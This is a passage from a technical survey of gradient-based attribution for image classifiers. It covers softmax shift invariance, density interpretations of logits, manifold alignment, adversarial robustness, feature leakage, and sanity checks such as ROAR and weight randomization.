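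Changing one number in the code usually alters many pixels together, much as a realistic change would. If the autoencoder were perfect, every image on the path would be realistic, but real autoencoders only approximate this.

Kim and colleagues compared methods by revealing or deleting pixels in order of their attribution scores and tracking the classifier's confidence. Across three image collections and three classifiers, their method beat straight-line integrated gradients in all nine combinations and scored best of all eight methods in eight of them. Two older methods also route the path through an autoencoder's code but don't avoid steep regions. One did worse than the straight line in all nine combinations, and the other did worse in eight. A more realistic path therefore did not improve the results by itself, at least on this measure, which relies on partly erased photographs. The choice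 of autoencoder also mattered. Of the four they compared on one classifier, the one that reconstructed images most accurately gave the worst attributions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a path that adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. They caution that the mathematical argument for this path doesn't guarantee faithful attributions. Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, use no baseline and instead alter the input until the classifier's confidence in its original answer falls below 1 per cent. Their path ends far from realistic behaviour, at images that people still recognise but the classifier mislabels, such as a goldfish that it classifies as a shark.

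All of these methods still use ordinary partial derivatives, so they can give different scores for two classifiers that agree on every realistic image, even when the path never leaves the data. Tangentially aligned integrated gradients does address direction. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes this method as choosing the baseline so that the final explanation lies in the tangent directions. For the forecasting models, such an explanation is a multiple of $(1, 0.5)$, so it would again give $x_1$ twice the score of $x_2$, even under $f_1$.

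## Why the gradients of image classifiers often look meaningful

Images have thousands of pixels but far fewer directions of realistic change, so training leaves most of an image classifier's gradient undetermined. Some gradient maps look like static, as one might expect, but many outline the object in the photograph, and people often take that as a sign that the method works.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, tried to explain these outlines. They first showed that the softmax function gives logit gradients a further freedom, which would remain even if every possible image were realistic.

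### A shift that leaves every probability unchanged

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding any function $g(x)$ of the input. The new probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\exp(S_c(x) + g(x))}{\sum_k \exp(S_k(x) + g(x))} = \frac{\exp g(x)\,\exp S_c(x)}{\exp g(x) \sum_k \exp S_k(x)} = P_c(x)$$

The gradient of every logit, however, changes by the gradient of $g$, and $g$ can be whatever one likes.

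Suppose a classifier distinguishes horses from cars using two inputs, the brightness $x_1$ of a pixel on the animal and the brightness $x_2$ of a pixel in a copyright watermark. Its logits are $2x_2$ for "horse" and $x_2$ for "car", so its decision depends only on the watermark. A second classifier adds $g = 10x_1$ to both logits. The table compares the two classifiers at the input $(1, 1)$.

| Quantity | First classifier | Second classifier |
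|---|---|---|
| Logits for horse and car | 2 and 1 | 12 and 11 |
| Probability of horse | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the horse logit | (0, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Gradient of the logit difference | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient of the horse probability | (0, 0.20) | (0, 0.20) |

The first classifier's logit gradient correctly marks the watermark. The second classifier's logit gradient marks the animal five times as strongly as the watermark, although the animal never affects that classifier's answers.

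The forecasting models $f_1$ and $f_3$ gave different forecasts for unrealistic inputs, but these two classifiers give the same probabilities for every input, so no one can tell them apart by querying only their probabilities. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent directions doesn't help, because $g$ can vary along the data manifold.

Training does little to determine the common term. The derivatives of the usual classification loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so in a linear classifier the sum of the classes' weight vectors stays at its initial value throughout training, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

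### Comparing one class with another

The natural reply is to take the gradient of something the shift can't affect, such as a probability or the difference between two logits. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because they also depend on the other classes' scores, but a classifier chooses a class by comparing all the scores. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes pairs of networks that behave identically near an input. Differentiating the probabilities gives both networks in a pair the same map, but differentiating the logits gives them very different maps.

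Class activation maps have the same problem. These coarse heat maps are weighted sums of a network's internal feature maps. According to *Beyond Softmax* (2025), adding the same constant to one feature's weight for every class can make that feature dominate the heat map without changing any class probability. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposes subtracting the map of a competing class, which cancels whatever the two maps have in common.

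With more than two classes, someone has to choose what to compare the predicted class against. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) offers either the average of the other logits or a smooth version of their maximum, which gives the largest logit the most weight. The average suits cases where the other classes have similar scores, and the smooth maximum suits cases where one of them dominates. Either way, the map explains only why the classifier chose one class over the alternatives, such as "horse" over "car". A feature that supports both classes equally drops out, even if it is the reason both scored higher than "teapot".

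*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented an earlier contrastive method, extended it to newer image networks, and concluded that computing the map from the softmax output ties it more closely to the prediction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses log-probabilities but notes that logit gradients are still the more common choice.

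Srinivas and Fleuret had anticipated part of this reply. The loss that training minimises is $-\log P_c$ for the correct class, and the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of $g$ appears in the loss gradient once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. But Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that loss gradients are unreliable for another reason. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, the slope can change by 1,000 while the loss changes by at most 0.001.

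This argument is weaker than the one about the shift, because the rippled loss isn't exactly the same as the original, and a reasonably smooth network cannot have such ripples. They also gave the more practical reason that, with two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is $1 - P_c$ times the gradient of the logit difference. When the classifier is 99.9 per cent confident, only a thousandth of that gradient is left, and small irregularities from training can outweigh it. The gradient of the logit difference doesn't shrink this way, so it is the safer choice for a confident two-class prediction.

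### Reading logits as log-densities

If a logit gradient can change freely while the classifier's decision stays the same, something other than the decision must produce the gradient's neat outlines. Srinivas and Fleuret looked for an explanation in a known connection between softmax and Bayes' rule.

1. Treat the exponential of each logit as a joint density of images and classes, $p(x, c) = \exp S_c(x) / Z$. The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal to 1.
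2. Use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of a class given the image. $Z$ cancels, and what remains is the softmax formula. Any softmax classifier can therefore double as a model of which images are likely.
3. Assume that all classes are equally common. The logit $S_c(x)$ then equals $\log p(x \mid c)$, the log-density of images in class $c$, plus a constant.
4. Take the gradient. The constant disappears, which leaves $\nabla S_c(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c)$.

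On this reading, the gradient of the horse logit shows which small changes would make the image more typical of horse photographs, according to an implicit density model inside the classifier. If that model resembled the distribution of real horse photographs, the changes would mostly affect the parts of the horse, and the map would outline the horse whether or not those parts distinguish horses from cars.

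The joint density is the product of the class probability and the overall density of the image, so the logit gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla S_c = \nabla \log P_c + \nabla \log p(x)$$

The first term concerns the decision. The second concerns how typical the image is of images in general. For the two horse classifiers at $(1, 1)$, the split is

$$(0,\ 2) = (0,\ 0.27) + (0,\ 1.73)$$
$$(10,\ 2) = (0,\ 0.27) + (10,\ 1.73)$$

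The shift changes only the second term, which represents how common different images are, and classification training does not constrain that term.

The four steps work for every softmax classifier, as long as the pixel values have a limited range so that $Z$ is finite, so they don't show that the implicit density is close to the real distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore hypothesized that the closer the implicit density is to that distribution, the more structured the gradient maps are, and proposed testing this.

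### Making the implicit density better and worse

To improve the implicit density, they added a score-matching term to the training loss. Score matching pushes the gradient of a model's log-density towards that of the data. The true density is unknown, but integration by parts turns the mismatch into an expression that needs only samples:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla^2 \log p(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla \log p(x)\|^2\right] + \text{constant}$$

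The trace is the sum of the second derivatives. For data that follow a bell curve with variance 1 and a model whose log-density is $-ax^2/2$ plus a constant, the expression in brackets averages $-a + a^2/2$, which is smallest at the correct value, $a = 1$.

Second derivatives take a lot of computation for a large network, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the trace by comparing the logit of an image with the logit of a slightly noisy copy. Training then favours logits that fall when noise is added. Training collapsed without a further penalty, because the model could reduce $J$ without limit by putting an ever sharper peak at every training image.

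They trained four versions of the 18-layer network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first used ordinary training, the second used score matching, and the third used "anti-score-matching", which makes the implicit density worse. The fourth only penalised large gradients. To check the densities, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise a class's logit, and recorded how often a separately trained network recognised the intended class in the result.

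| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The quality of the gradient maps varied with the values in the right-hand column. Score matching and the gradient penalty gave maps that matched the visible object much better than those of the ordinary network, and anti-score-matching gave the noisiest maps. The network with the clearest maps was therefore not the most accurate. Score matching lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points, although a search over settings found versions that lost less.

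The experiment supports a link between density and map quality but doesn't show that density is the cause. The gradient penalty's only explicit density term is the squared gradient, which also appears in $J$, yet the penalty did better than full score matching at generating recognisable images. Srinivas and Fleuret called this result surprising and didn't explain it. Perhaps the maps improved simply because the logits became smoother.

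Another result counts against the idea that ordinary networks' maps have structure because ordinary training happens to produce a fairly good density. On average, the ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy copies of images than for the images themselves, whereas a good model of photographs would do the reverse. The density was still of some use, since the second network recognised 59 per cent of the images generated from it, when guessing would give 1 per cent. The idea remained a conjecture, though Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that gradient descent might itself act as a mild gradient penalty.

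Six years later, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the same quantity over its full range in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained eleven versions of one network, with a weight $\alpha$ running from 0 (pure classification) to 1 (pure modelling of the images). They then compared the attribution maps with maps of the regions that people had clicked on as informative for recognising the object.

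The maps matched the human ones best at $\alpha = 0.3$. At 0 they were diffuse and broken up, and above 0.3 they became less focused again. More density modelling therefore helps only up to a point, which revises the 2020 hypothesis. The two-term formula suggests that this is because everything in a photograph, including the sky and the grass, affects how typical the photograph is. A gradient that increasingly reflects $\log p(x)$ is therefore less likely to single out the horse. Chang Ortega and colleagues describe their explanation for the best value of $\alpha$ as post hoc.

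### Gradients on a manifold with known directions

The density account predicts that if a classifier's implicit density peaks along the manifold of real images, its logit gradients at those images are tangent to the manifold. The density falls off steeply away from the manifold, but at the peak its slope in the normal directions is zero. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues proved a version of this prediction in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* and measured how close to tangent the gradients of trained classifiers are.

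The researchers generated their own images so that they would know the manifold exactly. They trained a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose decoder can also turn random codes into new images, on the MNIST digits. They trained a second network to assign labels. Then they drew random codes of ten numbers, decoded them into images of 32 by 32 pixels, and labelled the results. Each image is a smooth function of ten numbers, so the decoder's derivatives with respect to those numbers give the ten tangent directions exactly.

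This works only when a short code can produce convincing images. For CIFAR-10, Bordt and colleagues instead passed real images through an autoencoder with a code of 144 numbers and used the reconstructions as data. They used six datasets: MNIST, a copy of MNIST with enlarged images, a larger set that adds handwritten letters, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia, and retinal photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease.

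Their measure is the length of an attribution's tangent part divided by the length of the whole attribution. For the forecasting models it would be 0.45 for $f_1$ and 0.29 for $f_3$. With $k$ tangent directions among $d$ pixels, a random attribution scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$ rather than zero, because even a random vector points slightly along any surface. The table gives the averages on the digit images, where $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}024$.

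| Attribution | Share in the tangent directions |
|---|---|
| Random | about 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.40 |
| Gradient of an adversarially trained network | 0.68 |

Adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The ordinary network's gradient is three times as aligned as expected by chance, but it is still mostly normal. The measure compares lengths, so a share of 0.31 means that only about 10 per cent of the squared length is tangent. Even at a share of 0.68, more than half of the squared length is normal.

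Gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all had higher shares than the plain gradient on all six datasets. Gradient × input had the highest share on the small digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad on the letters and both medical collections. Some of this improvement may have little to do with the classifier. Multiplying a gradient by the image sets it to zero wherever the image is black, so for a white digit on a black background, the product takes the shape of the digit almost regardless of the classifier.

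These shares also come from logit gradients. Adding a suitable $g$ to every logit would change the shares without changing any probability, so a high share can't depend only on the classifier's decisions.

People do prefer tangent maps. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the tangent part of an attribution as the more structured image 580 times and never chose the normal part. When they compared two whole attributions for the same digit, they chose the more tangent one 315 times and the other 143 times. On CIFAR-10, they chose gradient × input 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times as the map that better highlighted the object. The participants knew nothing about explanation methods and judged only the images, so the study shows what makes a map look structured but not whether the map is faithful.

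The first version of *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* claimed that tangent attributions are more "structured and explanatory". The 2023 workshop version instead mainly claims that they are more "perceptually-aligned", meaning that they fit what people see in the image.

### Accuracy does not ensure alignment

A classifier that handles new images well does not necessarily have gradients tangent to the image manifold. Bordt and colleagues measured the share of the gradient that was tangent to the manifold during training on the digits. This share began at chance level and rose quickly in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline.

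They also proved that the hope is false in general. For any number of dimensions above one, they constructed a classification problem and a two-layer network of unlimited width that makes no errors on new data. The network's gradient is exactly tangent at more than 49 per cent of the inputs and exactly normal at more than 49 per cent. The network separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and training tends towards such solutions, so this behaviour can arise without tampering. The problem is artificial, though, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often real classifiers behave like this.

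### Why robust models have clearer gradients

By 2019, researchers had noticed that adversarially trained classifiers have much clearer gradient maps than ordinary ones. Following the gradient of such a classifier step by step can turn noise into a recognisable image. Researchers usually call these gradients perceptually aligned. This result was unexpected because adversarial training aims only to make the classifier robust, so that small changes to the input don't affect its answers.

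Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explained it by off-manifold robustness, which means that a model responds less to noise in the normal directions than to noise in the tangent ones. They proved that, for very small noise, the degree of off-manifold robustness and the alignment of the gradient are the same number. If $u$ is random noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and $u_{\text{off}}$ is its normal part, then a first-order approximation gives

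$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + u) - f(x)]^2} \approx \frac{\sigma^2\, \|\nabla f_{\text{norm}}\|^2}{\sigma^2\, \|\nabla f\|^2}$$

The left side is the share of the model's response to noise that comes from the normal part, and the right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its normal part. For the forecasting model $f_1$, both equal 0.8.

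The theorem restates alignment in terms of noise, so it doesn't explain why robust training produces it. Srinivas and colleagues gave an informal argument for why it does. A penalty on the squared gradient is the sum of a penalty on its tangent part and a penalty on its normal part. The classifier needs the tangent part to tell real images apart, so shrinking it reduces accuracy. Training can remove the normal part first, because shrinking that part doesn't affect performance on real data. A light penalty has the same effect on the linear forecasting model.

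They tested the argument on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, trained with several kinds of robustness objective at many strengths. They estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder, added tangent or normal noise to the images and measured how much the output changed. They also compared the gradient maps with the gradient of the log-density of images, which they estimated with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The results fell into three regimes.

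- With weak robustness, the classifiers were accurate, but normal noise changed their outputs more than tangent noise did. Their gradient maps looked little like the diffusion model's gradients.
- With Bayes-aligned robustness, the response to normal noise had fallen below the response to tangent noise, which had hardly changed. Accuracy was still good, and the maps resembled the diffusion model's gradients most closely.
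- With excessive robustness, the response to tangent noise fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the maps got worse again.

The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier possible with perfect knowledge of the data. Srinivas and colleagues saw the rise and fall of map quality with every kind of robust training they used, and again on small versions of ImageNet photographs. This is good evidence that normal sensitivity matters and that more robustness isn't always better. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to the middle regime.

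Later work has both adopted and limited this account. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic altered images, and cites off-manifold robustness as the reason their gradients are suitable. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a model associates with a class, and finds that they overlap at chance level for ordinary models and only slightly above it for the most robust ones. Both findings can be true, because this comparison covers whole collections of inputs while a tangent share describes one image at a time. But a robust model with clear gradients hasn't necessarily learned what natural images look like.

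### Clear maps from sparse gradients

There is another possible reason why the maps of robust models look clean. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied the most common form of adversarial training, in which the attack may change every pixel by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. Against a linear model with weights $w$, the attack can change the output by at most

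$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|)$$

Adversarial training therefore resembles a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which is known to set many weights to zero. Lunk and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer networks. As the amount of data and the network's width grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, a close variant of adversarial training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible error, one with a small sum of absolute derivatives and low complexity. A map in which most derivatives are close to zero has a few bright regions on a blank background.

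The forecasting example shows how this differs from alignment. A linear model forecasts perfectly if $w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 0.5$. Among such models, $(0.5, 0)$ has the smallest sum of absolute weights. The tangent solution $(0.4, 0.2)$ has the smallest Euclidean length, and training against attacks of limited Euclidean length would favour it instead. The solution $(0.5, 0)$ looks cleaner because it ignores $x_2$, but the real data give no reason to prefer $x_1$.

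In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found sparser gradients in adversarially trained networks, even when $\varepsilon$ was so small that accuracy barely changed. Training against attacks of limited Euclidean length did not increase sparsity. Bordt and colleagues used such attacks when they measured a tangent share of 0.68, so sparsity can't account for their result. The theorem also assumes that data occur everywhere in the input space, which leaves no normal directions to suppress. Gradient maps of robust networks probably look clean for more than one reason, and the relative importance of these reasons depends on the attack used in training.

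*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training makes saliency maps sharper, but finds that these maps are brittle in some cases. Blurring the network's intermediate activations during training gave maps that were both sparse and coherent.

### Does a good-looking map describe the decision?

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the gradient maps of their four CIFAR-100 networks by replacing the pixels that a map ranked lowest with the image's average colour and measuring how much accuracy the classifier kept. If a map is good, the classifier should be able to do without those pixels. When each network was tested with its own maps, the networks trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty did best, but they might simply have tolerated the damage better. So Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace for the same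 ordinary network.

The maps of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the ordinary network's dispensable pixels better than its own gradients did. The researchers took this as evidence that such maps are more explanatory. But a map computed from one network contains no direct information about another. The networks share training data, so the natural interpretation is that the better maps highlight the object, and that the ordinary network, like most accurate classifiers, relies on the object more than on the background.

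Bordt and colleagues obtained a more extreme version of this result on their digit images. They used a benchmark that deletes the pixels with the highest scores, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. Scoring each pixel by how far it lies in the tangent directions beat every explanation method they tried, although these scores don't depend on any classifier. They note that this scoring would fail if the images also contained objects irrelevant to the label. They also note that a random tangent attribution looks structured but is unrelated to the model, and would fail the tests that scramble a network's weights to see whether its map changes. They therefore regard tangent alignment as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. However, Mackey and colleagues found useful normal directions in language models, so tangent alignment may not be necessary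 either.

Srinivas and colleagues have the best evidence that clear gradients can reflect a classifier's decision. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. In pictures of cats and dogs on unrelated backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. They proved that the gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier's probabilities lie entirely in the signal. They then added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor and put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The letter is as realistic a part of these images as the digit, so modelling the images alone would not explain the weaker response to the letter.

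However, the division between signal and distractor depends on the data. In the horse photographs that Samek and Müller described, the watermark carried information about the label, so it belongs to the signal. A faithful map for a classifier that relied on the watermark would have to highlight it, and anyone who judged maps by how well they outline the horse would rate that map poorly.

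## Testing gradient explanations where the right answer is known

Nobody knows which pixels a classifier used to classify an ordinary photograph, so there is no known answer to check a gradient map against. One solution is to build images in which only one part carries information about the label.

Most uses of gradient maps assume that pixels with larger gradients, ignoring the sign, matter more to the prediction. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad rely on a version of the same assumption, since both average gradients. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption in cases where the right answer is known.

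### Images with an uninformative half

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the image's class. The null block shows a square patch of straight and slanted lines, whatever the class. The block on top is chosen at random.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without convolutions. Both classified 99.99 per cent of new images correctly, and blacking out the whole null block changed almost none of their answers, so they were clearly using the digit. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both blocks. The maps from adversarially trained versions of the same networks highlighted only the digit.

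Shah and colleagues suggested that the gradient for one image also picks up features that matter in other images. If the digit is at the bottom, the map would also highlight the top block because other images have their digit there. They called this feature leakage and tested it with a second dataset in which the digit is always on top. For standard networks trained on that dataset, the maps highlighted only the digit. These networks were right only about 55 per cent of the time when the digit was moved to the bottom, so they had not learned to recognise digits wherever they appear.

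They also tested whether the misleading gradients were left over from the random starting weights. On four ordinary image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. Leftover randomness is therefore an unlikely cause, although the test compared whole gradients and did not isolate the normal component.

### How a perfect classifier can leak

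Shah and colleagues analysed a stripped-down version of the problem. An input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are zero. The simplest classifier adds up the first five:

$$f_A(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

At the input $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ the score is 1, which is correct, and the gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers. The gradient rules out the last five but doesn't identify which of the first five contains the signal. The researchers proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer can behave the same way. Among the networks that separate the classes by the widest margin, at least one has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal could appear and zero elsewhere. A trained network with 10,000 hidden neurons also spread its gradient equally over the five positions.

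Another classifier, $f_B$, makes the same predictions on all real inputs but ignores small values. It replaces each $x_j$ between −0.5 and 0.5 with zero, and any other $x_j$ with twice its distance from that range, keeping the sign. At $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ its score is also 1, but its gradient is 2 for the first number and zero for the rest.

Adversarial training favours the second kind of classifier. Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35, the limit used in training. This can push $f_A$ down to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which gives the wrong class. The score of $f_B$ falls only to $2 \times (0.65 - 0.5) = 0.3$, because changes of 0.35 to the zeros have no effect. In the experiment, the adversarially trained network did mark only the position that held the signal.

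This is the same problem as with the two forecasting models. The patch in the null block never varies, so any small change to it produces an image that never occurs in the data. The leaked part of the gradient therefore lies in the normal directions. The network has learned from other images to respond to a digit in that position, and nothing in ordinary training suppresses this response when the digit is elsewhere.

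So the gradient of $f_A$ accurately measures sensitivity, since changing any of the first five numbers would alter the score. Shah and colleagues accept that such a response seems natural in hindsight, but they object that someone who sees a bright null block will think the lines in it influenced the answer.

Methods that measure contribution should do better. For $f_A$, gradient × input and occlusion both assign the whole score to the first number. But on BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues found that integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the null block when applied to standard networks. Since occlusion only queries the model, this shows that query-only methods can leak too. Covering a few pixels of the null block creates an image unlike any in training, which can shift the network's score even if its answer stays the same. These results are pictures without leakage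 scores, so they don't show which method leaked least.

*Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained on images with an added watermark that revealed the label, an added watermark that didn't, or no watermark. It concludes that attributions from integrated gradients and four related methods depend mainly on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is.

### Keeping the top or the bottom pixels

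BlockMNIST is artificial, so Shah and colleagues also tested the assumption on ordinary images, where no one knows the right answer. They used a test called DiffROAR to check whether the pixels with the largest gradients are at least more useful for classification than those with the smallest.

1. Train a classifier, compute its gradient for every image and rank the pixels by the size of the gradient.
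2. Make two altered copies of the dataset. In one, keep the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep the bottom $k$ per cent.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

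If the new networks reach 70 per cent on the top pixels and 75 per cent on the bottom ones, the result is −5 points, which is worse than the average of zero for a random ranking. The researchers used values of $k$ from 5 to 100 per cent and averaged five runs.

| Images | Network | Result for the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive at every $k$ below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP | No better than a random ranking at most $k$ |
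| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when $k$ is below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative when $k$ is below 40% |

Adversarially trained networks did much better on all four collections, and stronger adversarial training widened the gap between top and bottom pixels. On CIFAR-10 at $k = 20$ per cent, the standard versions of three other network designs scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, while the adversarially trained versions scored about 15. Gradient size seems to have been sometimes useful and sometimes misleading in standard networks. These scores are from 2021 and apply only to small MLPs and convolutional networks.

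### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Another approach needs no knowledge of the right answer. If a map explains a trained model, damaging the model should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

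Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a form of class activation map, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which follows the ordinary gradient calculation but discards negative values at each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was randomized, because both methods multiply by the image. But the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. These methods therefore pass only if the comparison keeps the signs. Sarpong and Commey list gradient × input as passing.

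Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the outcome also depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the map for a random network may well highlight the digit, as the correct map for a trained network would. In that case, similar maps are not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ, such as detecting whether someone had erased the bottom half of a digit. On these tasks the maps of Guided Backpropagation did change, and the test no longer gave a reason to prefer plain gradients.

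One of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks resembles BlockMNIST. They placed two small photographs together in random order, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group of classes. They showed only example maps, in which plain gradients highlighted just the relevant photograph, with no visible leakage. This may be because the irrelevant photograph varied between examples, which forced the network to learn to ignore it, whereas the irrelevant patch in BlockMNIST never changes. Neither paper tested this explanation.

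A map can also change because it is noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an almost perfect score on the test. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, and the covariance of two independent noise maps is zero. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a map that responds to the model from one that is noisy, and gradients of ReLU networks are noisy.

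Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't make the lake affect the output, so it should stay dark in the map whether those upper layers are trained or random. In a ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals past the randomized layers, the logits before and after randomizing a layer were still clearly correlated.

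They also compared the methods on an occlusion test, covering the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and measuring how much the classifier's output dropped. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, all of which had done better than it in the scrambling test. A method whose output doesn't depend on the model can't explain it, so failing the scrambling test on a suitable task is still informative. Passing is weak evidence; plain gradients, for example, pass the test but fail DiffROAR on CIFAR-10.

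### Deleting pixels and retraining

Occlusion tests usually delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall only because the altered images are strange, which is also a problem for query-only explanations.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there, but the original network could not use it.

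Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. DiffROAR adds a comparison with the bottom-ranked pixels. Shah and colleagues also ran their test without retraining, and the standard MLPs then appeared to satisfy the assumption even on Fashion MNIST.

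In ROAR's tests on three large image collections, deleting the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than deleting random ones, and often less. SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its variants, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring without averaging made the basic methods slightly better than random. Since squaring removes the sign, part of the basic methods' poor result came from ranking strongly negative scores as unimportant.

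### Which model does the new network explain?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the map. They argued that if its accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how the two can come apart. They generated inputs with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

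where the label says whether $z$ is positive. The vector $a$ is non-zero for only four features, so only those four contain the signal. The noise $\eta$ reaches all 16 features in different amounts, given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise in each feature. Hooker and colleagues then deleted the other twelve features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all twelve were gone. They took this as proof that only retraining recognises a bad ranking.

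But a linear model fitted to all 16 features uses those twelve. It gets the value of $\eta$ from them and subtracts it from the features that contain the signal. Deleting the twelve leaves that noise in place, so the original model did rely on them. The retrained model cancels the noise using only the four remaining features. ROAR correctly shows that the task can be done without the twelve features, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the original model worked.

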